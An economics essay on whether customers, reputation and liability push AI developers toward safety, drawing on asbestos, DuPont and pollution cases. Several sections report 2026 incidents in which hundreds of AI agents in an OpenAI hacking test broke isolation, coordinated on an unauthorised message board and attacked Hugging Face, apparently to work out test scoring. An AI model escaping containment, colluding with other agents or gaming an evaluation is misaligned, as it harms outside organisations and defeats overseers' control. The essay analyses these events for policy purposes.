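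Suppose switching to another developer's AI model costs a bank $200,000. At 10% interest, the bank will switch only if it expects a safer model to save it at least $20,000 a year. If it expects to save less, it tolerates the danger and the developer loses no revenue. But the switching cost also lets the developer charge the bank up to $20,000 a year more than a rival would for an equally good model, so the developer loses a larger margin if the bank leaves. Switching costs therefore weaken the punishment for small failures and can strengthen it for large ones. They also don't bind new customers, who matter a great deal to a growing company. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) analyzes the subject with a formal model in the tradition of Klein and Leffler.

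Encouragingly, corporate buyers resemble airlines choosing aircraft more than they resemble passengers, because they have technical staff and sign large contracts. But an airline that buys a badly built plane loses the plane, while a bank buying an AI model may care about a narrower set of dangers than the public does. Surveys of what such buyers want can therefore mislead. A bank that lists "security" on a procurement questionnaire may mean only that the supplier must not leak its documents, not that the model must refuse to help a stranger write malware. A manager can also tick "very important" without giving anything up. The contracts developers lose after a safety failure, when a rival offers similar price and performance, would be better evidence.

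### Did customers leave OpenAI?

OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 gave customers good reason to reconsider buying from it. A week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, it said they had also got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* that by October, OpenAI's search for further incidents had found nothing more severe than the attack on Hugging Face.

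None of this coverage shows whether customers left. Reuters described widespread worry within the AI industry but did not report any cancelled contracts, and businesses rarely announce why they change suppliers. A boycott or a lost government contract would be easier to spot than thousands of firms choosing another model when their contracts come up for renewal.

Rising revenue wouldn't show whether a scandal had reduced a developer's sales, either. GM's American sales grew in the year of its recalls, only slightly more slowly than the market. In an industry that is expanding much faster, growth could hide a far larger loss. A developer with revenue of $30 billion a year might reach $54 billion after a scandal when it would otherwise have reached $60 billion. Its revenue would have grown by 80% despite $6 billion a year in lost sales. Customers on annual contracts also keep paying for months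 after they have decided to leave. A private company's revenue often becomes public through unnamed sources, who may not explain whether an annual figure is one good month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

Comparing a company with its rivals, as Bosch and colleagues did for airlines, would work better, but it is difficult here because Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed or confirmed break-ins by their own models within weeks of OpenAI. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face had no large American developer with an obviously clean record to switch to. New models also came out during the same months, so a business that switched in September may have done so because another model wrote better code.

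OpenAI did take at least one costly step. In August it paused some of its training and said it did so for safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Fear of losing customers may have contributed, but so may fear of regulators and lawsuits, or alarm among its staff at what the models had done. The pause alone doesn't show which of these motives contributed.

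## What if harm appears late, or almost never?

Customers can punish a careless seller only after they find out what it did. If a product causes cancer after 20 years, there will eventually be plenty of evidence, but by then the seller has made its money and may have closed. If a careless seller causes a disaster once a century on average, it will probably go decades without one, and during that time its record will look the same as a careful seller's.

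### A guard that pays off in 20 years

Suppose the $25 chainsaw guard still prevents $100 of harm per saw, but the harm is an illness that appears 20 years after the sale. A dollar due in 20 years is worth less than a dollar today, because people can invest today's dollar in the meantime. At an annual interest rate of r, preventing the illness is worth 100/(1 + r)^20 dollars today. In the table, a seller that still exists when the illness appears bears the whole cost.

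| Who decides | Value today of preventing the illness | Worth $25? |
|---|---|---|
| Society, discounting at 3% | $55 | Yes |
| A seller that discounts at 8% | $21 | No |
| A seller that discounts at 3%, with a 5% chance each year of going out of business | $20 | No |
| A manager who will leave in five years and cares only about profits until then | Nothing | No |

Discounting isn't a market failure in itself. If everyone could earn 8%, the seller could invest the $25 instead of fitting the guard and have about $117 after 20 years, more than enough to pay for the harm. At 3%, the $25 would grow to only $45, so the guard would be the better use of the money. Even at 8%, investing is better only if money can compensate for the loss.

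The failure occurs because the seller gives late harm less weight than everyone else does. The seller may discount the future at a higher rate than society does, perhaps because its investors expect a high return for taking risks. The harm may also appear after the firm has closed or the manager who made the decision has left. A seller that discounts at 8% would fit the guard only if the illness appeared within 18 years, while a society that discounts at 3% would want it fitted if the illness appeared within about 47 years.

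None of this matters if buyers know about the illness when they buy the saw. A buyer who discounts at 3% would pay up to $55 more for the guard, and the seller would collect the money immediately, so it wouldn't matter whether the seller survived for 20 years. But if people have to learn from experience, a firm that sells 100,000 saws a year will have sold two million before the first buyer falls ill.

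### Asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre that manufacturers used in ships, buildings, car brakes and children's toys. People who breathe in the fibres can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or cancers such as mesothelioma, which kills quickly. According to White's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, 20 to 40 years usually pass between exposure and diagnosis. One study followed 370 insulation workers who had belonged to a union in 1942. Between 1963 and 1968, 113 of them died, compared with the 60 deaths normally expected.

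Doctors recognised in the 1920s that asbestos caused disease. Around the same time, life insurers in the United States and Canada stopped selling policies to asbestos workers. Insurers keep records of many deaths, so they could see the pattern more easily than any one worker or builder. By the 1930s, safer substitutes existed for many uses. Yet American asbestos consumption rose from 100,000 metric tons in 1932 to 700,000 in 1951, and peaked at 750,000 in 1974.

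In the 1930s the major asbestos producers commissioned research that demonstrated the danger, then kept the results secret. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, gave its workers medical examinations but did not tell them when they had asbestosis. The secret was easier to keep because the symptoms came on slowly and resembled those of other diseases. Many workers left their jobs without knowing they were ill.

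Delay also made future lawsuits cheap. At an 8% discount rate, a dollar of damages due 30 years after a sale costs the seller about ten cents at the time of sale. An insulation worker first won damages from the large manufacturers at trial in 1973. Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, when it faced about 16,500 claims and 500 new ones a month, according to the Cato Institute. By the start of 2001, 600,000 people had sued, and defendants and their insurers had spent an estimated $54 billion.

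American asbestos consumption fell to about 25,000 tons by 1994. White credits lawsuits more than regulation, because federal agencies achieved little in the 1970s while the number of suits grew rapidly. In Europe, where victims rarely sued, consumption fell more slowly until governments began to ban asbestos in the 1990s. But White concedes that the effects of lawsuits and regulation are hard to separate, because the first strict-sounding American limits on workplace exposure arrived at about the same time as the first successful suit. Customers who voluntarily stopped buying asbestos play almost no part in this history, partly because firms often bought the asbestos that other people breathed.

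### Deadlines for suing

A *limitation period* is a legal deadline for bringing a claim. If victims have three years from exposure and the illness takes 20 years to appear, the deadline passes 17 years before anyone is ill. They can still sue if the three years start when they discover the disease.

In the 1960s several American states began counting the deadline for workers' compensation claims from discovery of the disease instead of from exposure, and more asbestos workers filed claims. In 1969 Johns-Manville paid nearly $1 million to 285 employees with severe asbestosis, or about $3,500 each. White reports that in Switzerland and the Netherlands, deadlines that ran from exposure prevented many victims from receiving anything.

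Deadlines are useful because witnesses die, companies throw away records, and a firm that could face claims forever would struggle to get insurance or to close. But a deadline that runs from exposure most helps sellers whose products take longest to cause harm. In the guard example, it reduces what the seller expects to save in damages from $21 to nothing. Some legal systems also set a final deadline that runs from the sale, regardless of when the victim discovers the harm, and this has the same effect if the harm is slow enough.

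### DuPont's decision in 1984

Large, long-lived companies should care most about costs far in the future. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) therefore chose to study the American chemical maker DuPont, one of the largest and most respected companies, and used its internal documents to reconstruct one decision. DuPont made the non-stick coating Teflon with PFOA, a toxic chemical that accumulates in human blood. In 1984 its executives learned that PFOA had reached the water supplies of nearby communities.

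DuPont could have built an incinerator for $1 million and run it for another $1 million a year, a total cost of $18.8 million in 1984 value. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to people living nearby at $369 million, using deliberately cautious assumptions. DuPont doubled production without building the incinerator.

The company paid roughly $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and health monitoring, nearly all of it between 2005 and 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, those payments were worth about $100 million when the executives made their decision. The incinerator would therefore have made financial sense to them only if they thought the chance of having to pay was above 19%.

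So delay alone didn't make the pollution profitable, because the incinerator would still have saved DuPont about $80 million if the company had been certain to pay. If the whole $1.1 billion had been due at once, about a 2% chance of having to pay it would have been enough to justify the incinerator. Delay raised the required chance to 19%, and the company's secrecy helped keep the actual chance low. In 1991 executives refused to fund a health study that DuPont's own scientists wanted, and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

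Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put the chance below 19%, because DuPont's eventual liability depended on several unlikely events. For example, the victims happened to find a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies. This part of the argument is weaker, because almost any lawsuit looks like a string of coincidences in hindsight, and someone else might have caught DuPont another way.

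The evidence about the managers themselves is more convincing. By the time news of PFOA began to surface, everyone involved in the 1980s decisions had died, retired or escaped without a mention in the press. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for one's reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. The main victims were DuPont's neighbours, though, so the case is better evidence about whether courts and career concerns deter harm than about whether customers do.

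### Disasters that almost never happen

Suppose instead that the harm would be obvious at once, but a firm has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it each year. That firm has a 99% chance of going ten years without causing it. A firm ten times as dangerous, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, still has about a 90% chance of doing so.

A buyer who first thought a firm was equally likely to be the safer or the riskier kind would, after ten years without harm, be only 52% sure it was the safer kind. Becoming 95% sure would take about 325 years without harm.

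Buyers can still notice a harm that is rare for each unit sold if the seller sells enough units. If one saw in 10,000 injures somebody and a firm sells 200,000 a year, its saws will cause about 20 injuries a year. Buyers or journalists can easily tell that firm from one whose saws cause 200. They can't compare nuclear plants or oil tankers this way, because a single accident may be the whole record.

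In principle, liability can still give the seller the right incentive. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, a precaution that reduces its yearly chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 saves $90 million a year on average, and a seller certain to pay the whole loss would spend up to that amount. But even without the precaution, a manager who stays five years has a 95% chance of leaving before a disaster happens. If the precaution costs $50 million a year, a manager who skips it will probably appear to have run the firm well.

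Managers may also persuade themselves that their firm is safe. After ten years without visible harm, the safety budget starts to look like waste. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) notes that decades of research show that success often makes organisations complacent.

Polinsky and Shavell cite psychological research in which people overestimated unlikely product risks and underestimated likely ones, so buyers don't always ignore rare dangers. But buyers who fear a whole industry may still not know which firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm and which has a 1 in 100 chance.

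### What AI users learn quickly, and what they don't

Most errors by AI models appear quickly. A programmer finds out within minutes that the code doesn't run, and a bank hears from customers the same day that its assistant has quoted the wrong interest rate. For errors like these, frontier AI meets the timing condition better than cars or drugs do.

Harm may also build up over years of use. People who rely on a model for their work may gradually lose skills and notice only when they have to manage without it. People who turn to a chatbot for company may see less of their friends. Research on AI companionship is still new, and the experiments are short. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. It reports no overall effect on loneliness or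 on relationships with other people.

*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a four-week study in which the heaviest users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But some of the users who fared badly already had problems with chatbots or few social contacts, so their heavy use may have been partly a symptom of existing problems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a much bigger trial, with 2,028 British adults, but it also ran for only four weeks. A trial that short would miss harm that takes years to appear, as the harm from asbestos did.

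In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept up heavy or intimate use reported lower well-being, which was associated mainly with spending less time with other people in person.

The effect was small. Someone who initially used the service more than about five in six of the others ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being by this route (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Nobody assigned people to use the service more or less, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so people who see little of their friends may turn to chatbots, rather than chatbots causing them to see their friends less.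 It is reasonable to suspect a slow harm, but the studies haven't established one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the people who used the service most intensively at the start were much more likely to still be using it a year later. If heavy use turns out to be harmful, it will harm the seller's most loyal customers most, and their repeat business will look like a sign that they are satisfied.

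### Catastrophes, new models and near misses

There is almost no track record from which to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe. Developers have sold chat assistants to the public for about four years, and a developer with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have had a 96% chance of avoiding one in that time. Even a long clean record would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for an oil tanker, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also lists overconfidence among the distortions in the AI industry, which is young and has many start-ups funded by venture capital.

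AI developers may well learn faster than these figures suggest, because they replace their models within months. A carmaker may need years to design out a fault, but an AI developer can correct one in the next release. Large-scale use also exposes rare failures. A one-in-a-million failure that a bank's own tests would miss occurs about 1,000 times in a billion conversations, so a developer that looks for it can find and fix it.

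Rapid replacement helps much less with slow harms. By the time a study has followed users for a year, the developer may have replaced the model they started with, and it can reply that the findings don't apply to the new one. OpenAI has already replied this way about the model that Wan Bowen used. Replacement doesn't help with catastrophes either. If a model has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a disaster and is on sale for six months, there is a 99.5% chance that it will be withdrawn without having caused one.

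Near misses are a more promising source of evidence. Georgetown University reports that analysts define them as "outcomes that could have been worse but for the intervention of good fortune". Suppose there are 100 near misses for every disaster. A firm with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster then has about one near miss a decade, and a firm with a 1 in 100 chance has about ten. If buyers could see every near miss, they could tell the two firms apart within a decade instead of centuries.

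Airlines do learn from some near misses. Madsen and colleagues studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. The airlines did not become safer after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger. They also have unusual help because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, a federal agency investigates every civil aircraft accident.

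The break-ins by AI models in 2026 gave developers a series of near misses. The attack on Hugging Face was an obvious one, and Anthropic searched its own test runs because of it. Google did not announce its model's break-ins, on the grounds that they had done no harm, which is the kind of reasoning that leads an organisation to ignore a near miss. The incidents are evidence about only some dangers. A developer that has learned to keep its models inside a test environment may be no better at stopping them from helping someone build a weapon.

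Customers would also have trouble using published near misses to compare developers, because a developer that looks harder finds more of them. Suppose the safer firm has one near miss a decade and finds and publishes 80% of its near misses, while the more dangerous firm has ten and finds and publishes 5%. On average, the safer firm would report 0.8 near misses a decade and the more dangerous firm 0.5, so a customer who chose the firm with the shorter list would usually choose the more dangerous one.

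## What if the people harmed are not the buyers?

Even if customers knew exactly how dangerous every firm's product was, including dangers that take decades to appear, they would have little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. Better labels, records and research can fix a market in which buyers don't know the risks, but not one in which buyers know the risks and other people bear them.

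The chainsaw guard costs $25 and prevents $100 of expected harm. Suppose $85 of that harm would fall on bystanders, who have no legal claim if a saw injures them. The guard is then worth only $15 to the buyer.

| Saw | Production cost | Harm to buyer | Harm to bystanders | Cost the buyer counts | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | $200 | $50 | $100 | $250 | $350 |
| Guard | $225 | $35 | $15 | $260 | $275 |

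The saw's guard costs $25 and provides $100 of benefit, but only $15 of that benefit goes to the buyer. A well-informed buyer therefore prefers the saw without the guard by $10, although fitting it would produce a net gain of $75 across everyone affected. Firms would fit the guard only if at least a quarter of its benefit went to buyers. Better information can make things worse, because buyers who wrongly thought they received the full $100 benefit would pay for the guard until they learned otherwise.

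The market also sells too many saws. With the demand figures used earlier, competing firms would sell 225,000 bare saws, which would do $22.5 million of harm to bystanders. The efficient outcome is 200,000 guarded saws, which would do $3 million of harm. A law requiring the guard would solve only part of the problem, because firms would still sell 215,000 guarded saws. The extra 15,000 would go to people who value them at less than their total cost, including the harm to bystanders.

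In principle, bystanders could help pay for the guard. Buyers would contribute $15, so bystanders would need to find only $10 to prevent $85 of harm, which is the kind of bargain Coase described. But nobody knows in advance whom a saw will hurt. If 1,000 people might walk past it, the guard is worth 8.5 cents to each of them, and each would rather let the others pay.

### Customers and strangers

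Polinsky and Shavell exclude harm to strangers from their case against product liability, because market pressure doesn't protect people who aren't customers. Their examples include pedestrians hit by pizza drivers, tourists kept off a beach by an oil spill, and passers-by hurt when a crane collapses.

They also argue that when a product harms people other than its buyers, liability is useful partly because it raises the price. Customers who know that a restaurant's pizza might poison them will be cautious without a price rise. But if its delivery drivers keep hitting pedestrians, customers will ignore those injuries unless the price of the pizza includes their cost. Making the restaurant pay for the injuries gives the owner a reason to hire better drivers, and the higher price moves some customers to restaurants whose deliveries do less damage.

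The line between customers and strangers is harder to draw than the pizza example suggests. In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky briefly ask who would count as a bystander if the law protected only bystanders, one of several practical difficulties they raise. The difficulty shows in one of their examples, in which a grandfather buys a can of tuna and a child eating a sandwich made from it bites on a nail. The child bought nothing, yet most grandfathers would pay as much to protect a grandchild as to protect themselves.

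Market pressure therefore depends on how heavily the buyer weighs the victim's injury, whether or not the victim bought the product. An employer who buys saws for its staff will give some weight to their injuries, because injured workers miss shifts and dangerous jobs command higher wages. In the chainsaw example, buyers would pay for the guard if they valued a dollar of harm to bystanders at about 12 cents or more. That threshold rises with the cost of the guard, and would be 53 cents if the guard cost $60.

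Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that keeping liability for injuries to bystanders makes sense as a safety measure only if liability makes firms more careful. That is awkward for anyone who doubts that liability for injuries to customers makes firms more careful. It doesn't refute Polinsky and Shavell, though, who argue that liability adds little where market pressure already works.

### Who should pay when a buyer hurts someone else?

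A saw injures bystanders only when someone uses it, so the law could make the user pay for those injuries instead of the manufacturer. Hay and Spier find that this works perfectly in a simple model if users can afford to pay. A user who must pay for every injury to others will handle the saw carefully, demand a guard, and buy the saw only if it is worth its full cost, including those injuries.

Many users can't afford to pay the damages they would owe. Suppose an injury to a bystander costs $1 million and the typical user has $100,000. The user can then pay only a tenth of the bystander's loss, so the guard saves them $15 from their own injuries and $8.50 in expected damages. The total of $23.50 is still less than the guard's $25 price.

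Hay and Spier propose *residual-manufacturer liability*, in which the user pays as much as they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the example, the manufacturer covers nine-tenths of each injury and must include that cost in its price. The guarded saw sells for $238.50 and the bare one for $290, so buyers choose the guard and buy the efficient number of saws. Users are still too careless with the saw because they risk only their $100,000. The same reasoning applies to a user who has plenty of money but whom victims will probably never identify.

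Making the manufacturer liable can backfire when some customers are much more dangerous than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 potential buyers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one does $300 of harm with it and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If it is liable, it has to add the average harm of $3 to the price, and at $13 all the harmless customers leave. Only the dangerous buyer is left, so the price rises to $310 to cover the full $300 of harm, and that buyer still buys.

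Total gains fall from about $296 to one cent. But this calculation counts the dangerous buyer's enjoyment as a benefit, which is hard to accept if the buyer is a murderer. Hay and Spier acknowledge in a footnote that some people would leave such benefits out. If those benefits are left out, the harmless buyers gain $296.01 and the victims lose $300, so society is slightly better off if the manufacturer is liable.

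Buyers who can pay for the harm they cause also lose out. In another of Hay and Spier's examples, each buyer does $4 of expected harm, and half of them can't pay for it. If everyone buys, the price has to rise by $2 to cover the harm done by those who can't pay. A buyer who can pay then bears $6, the $2 price increase plus $4 in expected damages, despite doing only $4 of expected harm.

Both problems arise because the manufacturer can't tell its customers apart. If it could, it would charge dangerous customers more or refuse to serve them, and everyone else would pay a fair price. Hay and Spier also ask how far liability should extend. They suggest placing more of it on suppliers who can do the most to prevent harm, and on suppliers whose products are mainly used to cause harm. The man who bombed the Oklahoma City federal building in 1995 used fertilizer, diesel fuel and a rented truck. Holding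 the fuel company liable would mostly raise the price for people who need diesel for ordinary purposes.

### What do polluters lose?

Firms that break environmental rules usually hurt people who live near their sites, not their customers, so they are a good test of whether firms lose business when they harm strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in such firms' share values with their fines, damages and clean-up costs. Any fall beyond those costs would suggest that investors expected customers, suppliers or staff to turn against the firm.

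They found that the firms lost significant value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary with the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and documented fines for 148 of them. Harming strangers was expensive mainly because regulators and courts penalized it, so without them most of the loss would probably have disappeared.

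Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced this result in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They repeated the analysis on more recent cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less than in the earlier period, even though the average legal penalty was higher.

Firms that deceive their own investors suffer much more damage to their reputations. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of financial misreporting that uses a similar method, estimates that this damage was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The comparison is imperfect because false accounts also give investors a reason to doubt everything else the firm has told them. But the contrast is what we would expect from Polinsky and Shavell's argument, since people punish a firm far more readily when they will deal with it again themselves.

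Some evidence suggests that markets do penalise companies for harming people who are not their customers. Flammer (2013) found that share prices fall when the press reports that a company has harmed the environment and rise when it reports an environmentally friendly initiative. Expected fines could explain the falls, but they less easily explain the rises, and Flammer argues that good environmental behaviour gives firms a competitive advantage. However, companies choose which initiatives to announce, and they will tend to choose those that also save money or please customers.

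### Safety that makes the product worse

Some precautions that protect bystanders, unlike a guard, make the product less useful to the buyer. A sensor that stops a saw whenever anyone comes close might cost nothing to install and prevent $85 of harm to bystanders, but the interruptions might cost the buyer $30 of working time. A seller that fitted the sensor would have to cut the saw's price by $30. So sellers may leave out even a precaution that costs nothing to install, and a buyer who gets one has a reason to disable it.

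Cars have the same problem. A heavier car generally protects its own occupants better in a collision but does more damage to whatever it hits. *Pounds That Kill* (2014), by the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer, estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises occupants' risk of death by 40 to 50%, after allowing for the weight of their own vehicle. The paper put the total cost that drivers impose on others in this way at $136 billion a year in the United States, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon.

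Better information about crash safety doesn't reduce the danger that heavy cars pose to people in other cars. A buyer who studies the statistics may well choose a heavier car, which gives other drivers more reason to buy heavy cars to protect themselves. Volvo can charge more for protecting the family inside the car, but a manufacturer that made its cars lighter to protect other families would be asking its customers to accept more danger.

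### Whom can frontier AI hurt?

Frontier AI can hurt people at very different distances from the sale, and market pressure weakens as the distance grows.

| Victim | Example | Would a buyer pay to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber | Follows wrong tax advice | Yes, if they know the risk |
| A deployer | Its assistant leaks company files | Yes, and it has staff who can check |
| A deployer's customer | A bank's assistant misstates the terms of a loan | Partly, since the bank fears complaints |
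| Someone a deployer makes decisions about | A faulty screening tool rejects a job applicant | A little, mainly from fear of lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Someone with no connection to the sale | A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | Hardly at all |

People who use a chat assistant for free don't fit neatly into the table. They pay nothing, so a developer can't charge them more for a safer assistant. But the developer hopes some of them will subscribe later, and they can leave as easily as subscribers can.

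Some victims are also customers. A hospital may use a developer's model to summarise patient notes and later suffer an attack by someone who used the same model. As a customer, the hospital can demand accurate summaries, but its subscription gives it no similar influence over what the developer lets other customers do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

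The agents were taking a test of their ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI asked outside investigators, including METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to look into what happened. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to work out how the test would be scored, and less to steal the answers.

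The intrusion at Hugging Face came from an internal test at OpenAI. No customer had ordered the test or stood to gain from it, so there was no sale in which anyone could have bargained for better precautions. Suppose stronger isolation would have cost OpenAI $10 million a year and prevented $40 million a year of expected damage to other companies. OpenAI would have had a financial reason to pay for the isolation only if it expected to bear at least a quarter of that damage, through lawsuits or in some other way.

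Customers probably do put some pressure on the developer, because they learned something about their own risks from the attack. Customers learn nothing about the pizza from a delivery driver's accident, but a bank that reads about agents leaving a test environment may reasonably wonder whether the agents it uses would stay within their limits. Market pressure should therefore work better for failures of control than for most harm to strangers. The bank will pay only for the protection it needs itself, though, and it may be content if the developer secures the product it buys and leaves the internal tests as they were.

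Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It noticed the attack and told the public, and many people who build AI products know the company well. The organisations that Anthropic contacted about break-ins by its models had not noticed them, and a small business that doesn't notice a break-in can't warn the developer's customers.

### When the customer wants to do harm

Nobody wanted the harm in the Hugging Face case, but a customer who uses a model to write malware or run a fraud is paying to harm strangers. A precaution that prevents the harm makes the product worthless to that customer. Developers probably lose little by turning such customers away, since criminals are unlikely to be a large share of their sales, and the main expense is telling them apart from everyone else.

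Suppose a developer receives a million questions about computer security, and 100 of them come from criminals. Each criminal who gets an answer does $5,000 of harm on average, and each honest user who gets a refusal loses $2 of value. The developer can choose between two filters:

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest questions refused | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost to honest users | $20,000 | $4,000 |
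| Criminal questions refused | 90 | 50 |
| Harm to strangers prevented | $450,000 | $250,000 |

The strict filter is better for society by $184,000, but customers value the loose one $16,000 more and would prefer no filter at all. For example, a security engineer who asks how an attack works in order to block it may well see a refusal as a defect.

Customers do give developers a reason to make filters more accurate, but only by reducing mistaken refusals. They will pay for a filter that stops the same 90 criminals while refusing only 1,000 honest users, and that improvement puts nobody else at greater risk. They won't pay extra for a filter that catches 95 criminals instead of 90, because it is no more useful to them.

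The manufacturers in Hay and Spier's analysis have little control over a product once they have sold it, but a developer that runs its own model can see what an account is doing and close it. It can also ask security professionals to prove who they are, then answer their questions more freely. If it can separate honest customers from criminals this way, making it pay for misuse need not drive the honest ones away. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this control and is then in much the same position as a gun manufacturer.

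Criminals can also ask for things that look innocent. An accountant and a fraudster may both want the same convincing email about an unpaid invoice. To tell them apart, the developer has to judge each customer's behaviour over time, which means monitoring customers more closely than many of them would like.

### Do buyers, investors and employees care about strangers?

Developers do refuse some dangerous requests, so they must have some reason to. One reply to the whole argument is that developers depend on people who care about what happens to outsiders. Businesses don't want to buy from a notorious supplier, investors worry about scandals, and engineers want to be proud of their work.

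A developer that cares only a little about strangers may still take cheap precautions. It would choose the stricter of the two filters if it counted only 8 cents of every dollar strangers lost. It would have to count 35 cents to choose the sensor that interrupts the saw. A developer could therefore run a malware filter out of real concern for strangers and still decline a precaution that noticeably slows its product.

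Business buyers also have a selfish reason to care, because criminals might use the model against them. But this gives each business very little reason to act alone. Suppose misuse of a model costs 10,000 businesses $1,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. If one business switched to another developer, and this led the first developer to reduce misuse by a ten-thousandth, the switch would prevent $1,000 of harm but save the business itself only 10 cents. A group of large customers could do much more by acting together, for example by insisting on the same safeguards in all their contracts.

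Deployers have more reason to worry about harm from their own products than about harm from other uses of the same model. If a bank's lending tool treats applicants unfairly, newspapers will write about the bank, but nobody will blame the bank when a stranger uses the same model to write malware.

Investors who own shares in nearly every large company might want a developer to consider the damage it does to other companies. An index fund gains nothing when a developer saves $10 million but costs the fund's other holdings $40 million. But the fund has no stake in other victims, such as public hospitals and private individuals. Founders and early investors with most of their wealth in one developer also have little financial reason to care about losses at other companies. The evidence from polluters suggests that investors respond to harm done to strangers mainly when they expect the law to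 make the firm pay for it.

Employees may be the most effective of the three groups, because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and see things that customers can't. If 2,000 of them would each accept $20,000 a year less to work for a careful developer, it could spend $40 million a year on protecting strangers at no net cost. Employees can also talk to the press, as OpenAI employees did about the German wiki site.

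However, employees who own shares in their company lose money when it turns down profitable business. The most worried may resign, which leaves the decisions to colleagues who are less concerned. Managers can also overrule their staff, as DuPont's executives did over the health study.

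## Can the seller pay for the damage it could cause?

If customers won't pay to protect strangers, the threat of a lawsuit is often the main financial reason a seller has to protect them. But a company can't lose more than it has, and it knows that limit when it decides how careful to be. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, credit the first analyses of how insolvency affects care to Summers (1983), Landes and Posner (1984), and Shavell (1986). Shavell's paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, is the usual starting point. It observes that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000.

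### A $5 million precaution

Suppose a chemical company could have an accident that does $1 billion of damage to its neighbours. A $5 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. That reduces the expected harm by $10 million, so the precaution is worth buying.

Under strict liability, a company with several billion dollars would buy the $5 million precaution, because its expected bill would fall from $20 million to $10 million. A company with $300 million would not buy it, because it can lose only $300 million, so its expected bill would fall from $6 million to $3 million, which saves less than the precaution costs. The precaution pays for itself only if the company has at least $500 million, which is the $5 million cost divided by the one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of an accident.

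That threshold doesn't depend on the size of the harm. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, it would be worth spending up to $1 billion to cut its chance by one percentage point. The company with $300 million would still spend no more than $3 million.

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause can also take on work that it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses. In the chemical example, suppose the plant earns $8 million before any spending on care. It causes $20 million of expected harm without the precaution. With the precaution, the remaining harm and the cost of the precaution total $15 million. Both totals exceed the plant's earnings, so it should close. But the owner expects to pay only $6 million in damages, so it keeps the plant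 open for an expected profit of $2 million.

Shavell finds that this problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes the care the court requires owes nothing. Suppose courts require the $5 million precaution. The company with $300 million can then avoid an expected bill of $6 million by spending $5 million, so it buys the precaution. The assets a company needs before it will buy the precaution drop from $500 million to $250 million. This advantage depends on the court knowing which precaution to require, which is easier for a chemical plant than for a new technology.

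Companies in this position also have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If full cover for the $1 billion accident were sold at its expected cost, a company that didn't take the precaution would pay a premium of $20 million. For the company with $300 million, $14 million of that would cover damage it would not have to pay for if it were uninsured.

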